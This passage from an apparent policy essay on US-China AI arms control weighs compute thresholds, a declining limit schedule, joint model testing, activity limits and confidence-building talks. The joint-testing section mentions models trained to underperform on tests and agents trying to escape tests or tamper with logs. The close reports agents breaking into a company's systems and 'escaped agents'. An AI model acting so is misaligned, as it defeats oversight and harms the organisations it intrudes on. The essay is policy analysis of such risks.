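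The lower limit also gains time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it takes about six and a half years to fall a thousandfold. A developer restricted to 10^24 operations would need that long to match what 10^27 could achieve when the agreement began. With the slower and faster rates that Ho and colleagues considered plausible, the delay would be about four to twelve years. Someone who expects an agreement to last for decades, or who thinks today's models are already close to dangerous, has good reason to choose the lower limit.

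But a low limit is harder to enforce. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about a month at 40 per cent utilisation, and they fit in a building that looks much like a hospital from above. Reaching 10^27 would take a hundred thousand chips over nine months, at a site satellites can easily see. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor very small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach their ban, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring of training begins. They also set a separate ban at 10^23 operations for training an existing model further, which makes sense because later training can add a lot of ability with little compute.

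Proposals with the same ban can still differ in strictness. A developer could reach 10^27 operations in 116 days at the fastest speed Aguirre would allow. It would take more than three years under the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, which would give an inspector many chances to notice.

The same compute limit would also affect the two rivals differently. The side with more chips would give up more, while the side with better algorithms could build more capable models below the limit. Washington might suspect that the limit favored efficient companies such as DeepSeek, and Beijing might suspect that it protected an American lead in methods. This is an inference from how compute limits work. Neither government has made the argument in formal negotiations, but it would probably come up early if they held them.

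### A limit that falls as methods improve

Governments could publish a schedule that lowers the limit as algorithms become more efficient. Suppose two states set a ban at 10^26 operations in January 2027 and agree to halve the limit every eight months. The table shows how long sites of two sizes would take to reach the limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Date | Limit | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
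|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10^26 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| January 2029 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 36 days | 1 year |
| January 2031 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| January 2033 | 2 × 10^23 | 14 hours | 6 days |

The limit would have the stability that matters to a rival, since anyone could look up its value years ahead. It would also stay closer to the same level of danger than a fixed number would. But violations would become harder for a rival to detect each year. Satellites reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, and by 2031 a developer could break the ban within weeks at a site too small for them to find reliably. Faster chips would make detection even harder.

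The schedule could also be wrong. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every five months, the limit would be about 12 times too high after four years. If it halved every 14 months, the limit would be about six times too low, and companies would complain, with some justification, that the agreement banned harmless work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel revise the number, guided by their ability tests and leaving a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. A panel could correct a bad forecast, but a rival could no longer predict the limit, and each revision would give the two sides something to dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying policies that would slow the decline itself, such as bans on some research. A government would then have to police ideas as well as chips, which seems much harder.

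### Compute first, then joint tests

States could also use compute to choose which models to examine, as Heim and Koessler recommend to regulators, and then jointly test those models. That would track danger better than compute alone.

Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of inspection. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, recall that the United States and the Soviet Union had to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers are trying to determine a model's abilities and aims from its internal workings, but experts do not yet agree that the results are conclusive.

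Yuyuan Tantian is more hopeful. It argues that training a leading model is very expensive but testing one for safety is less demanding, and that risk assessments should be open to independent verification. That would support joint testing, at least in principle.

Capability tests would be hard to rely on under a treaty because each state would want its model to test below the limit. A company testing its own model usually has some interest in learning what it can do, but a government hiding a weapon could train the model to do badly on the tests. Testers from the other side could guard against this by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities, but the access they needed would also let them steal it. Tests of hacking would also reveal which software flaws each side already knew about.

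Joint tests would be more likely to succeed if they started with loss of control. Both governments would benefit from knowing whether an agent tries to escape a test or tamper with its logs, and neither would reveal much by sharing its test methods. But only the participating states could tell whether a model had crossed the line. The line would also shift over time, because models eventually score near the maximum on old tests, and the partners would have to agree on which score on a new test was equivalent.

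### Limits on particular activities

A shared limit could forbid an activity, such as letting AI systems carry out AI research without people. If the main fear is that AI progress will accelerate beyond anyone's control, this limit would address the danger more directly than a limit on training compute. It would also need less updating, because better algorithms would not change which activity is forbidden. But a laboratory could cross the line gradually, with no change visible from outside, as Abecassis objected to MAIM's version of it.

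China's draft export rules show that a government can at least put numbers on autonomy. According to Rong, they would restrict agent technology that does any of these things:

- breaks a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the individual steps;
- coordinates at least 60 agents at once, subject to limits on delay and disagreement;
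- chooses among at least 200 outside tools, with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

These figures include the number of agents working together, which the European and Californian thresholds leave out. Hundreds of agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, well above the threshold of 60. But the figures would make a poor danger line. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time, so an agent could meet the first condition and still be too unreliable to do much damage. Many useful office products, meanwhile, might meet the third. The figures are more useful for a government deciding which technology to keep at home than for deciding what nobody should build.

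Rules that require a person to approve a specific step, such as starting a large training run, would be easier to audit because approvals leave records, but they would not ensure that the person understood what they were approving. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military actions involving AI. Their agreement covered an activity, which may be a sign that limits on activities are easier to negotiate than numerical limits, even if they are harder to check.

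### Talks without a fixed limit

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time for AI arms control has come. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments did not let them lead the development of nuclear weapons, and the technology can change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. Agreed limits can also lapse, as New START's cap on American and Russian nuclear warheads did in February 2026.

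As an alternative, they point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The Super Intelligence Dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could do the same. Officials could ask each other why their countries' documents use 10^26 and what, if anything, they think changes at that level. They could also discuss a new kind of danger within weeks, without waiting for either country to amend a law.

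Talks would be a valid guide to danger only if officials spoke frankly, and each government has reasons to exaggerate some fears and conceal others. The results would be of little use to other countries unless the participants published them. No one could count on an understanding between two leaders to last after they left office.

Even modest exchanges could prevent a serious mistake, however. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that had no quarrel with the United States. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack. A prior arrangement to report escaped agents, with a phone number to call, would have helped it decide. The two governments could make such an arrangement without agreeing on a compute threshold.
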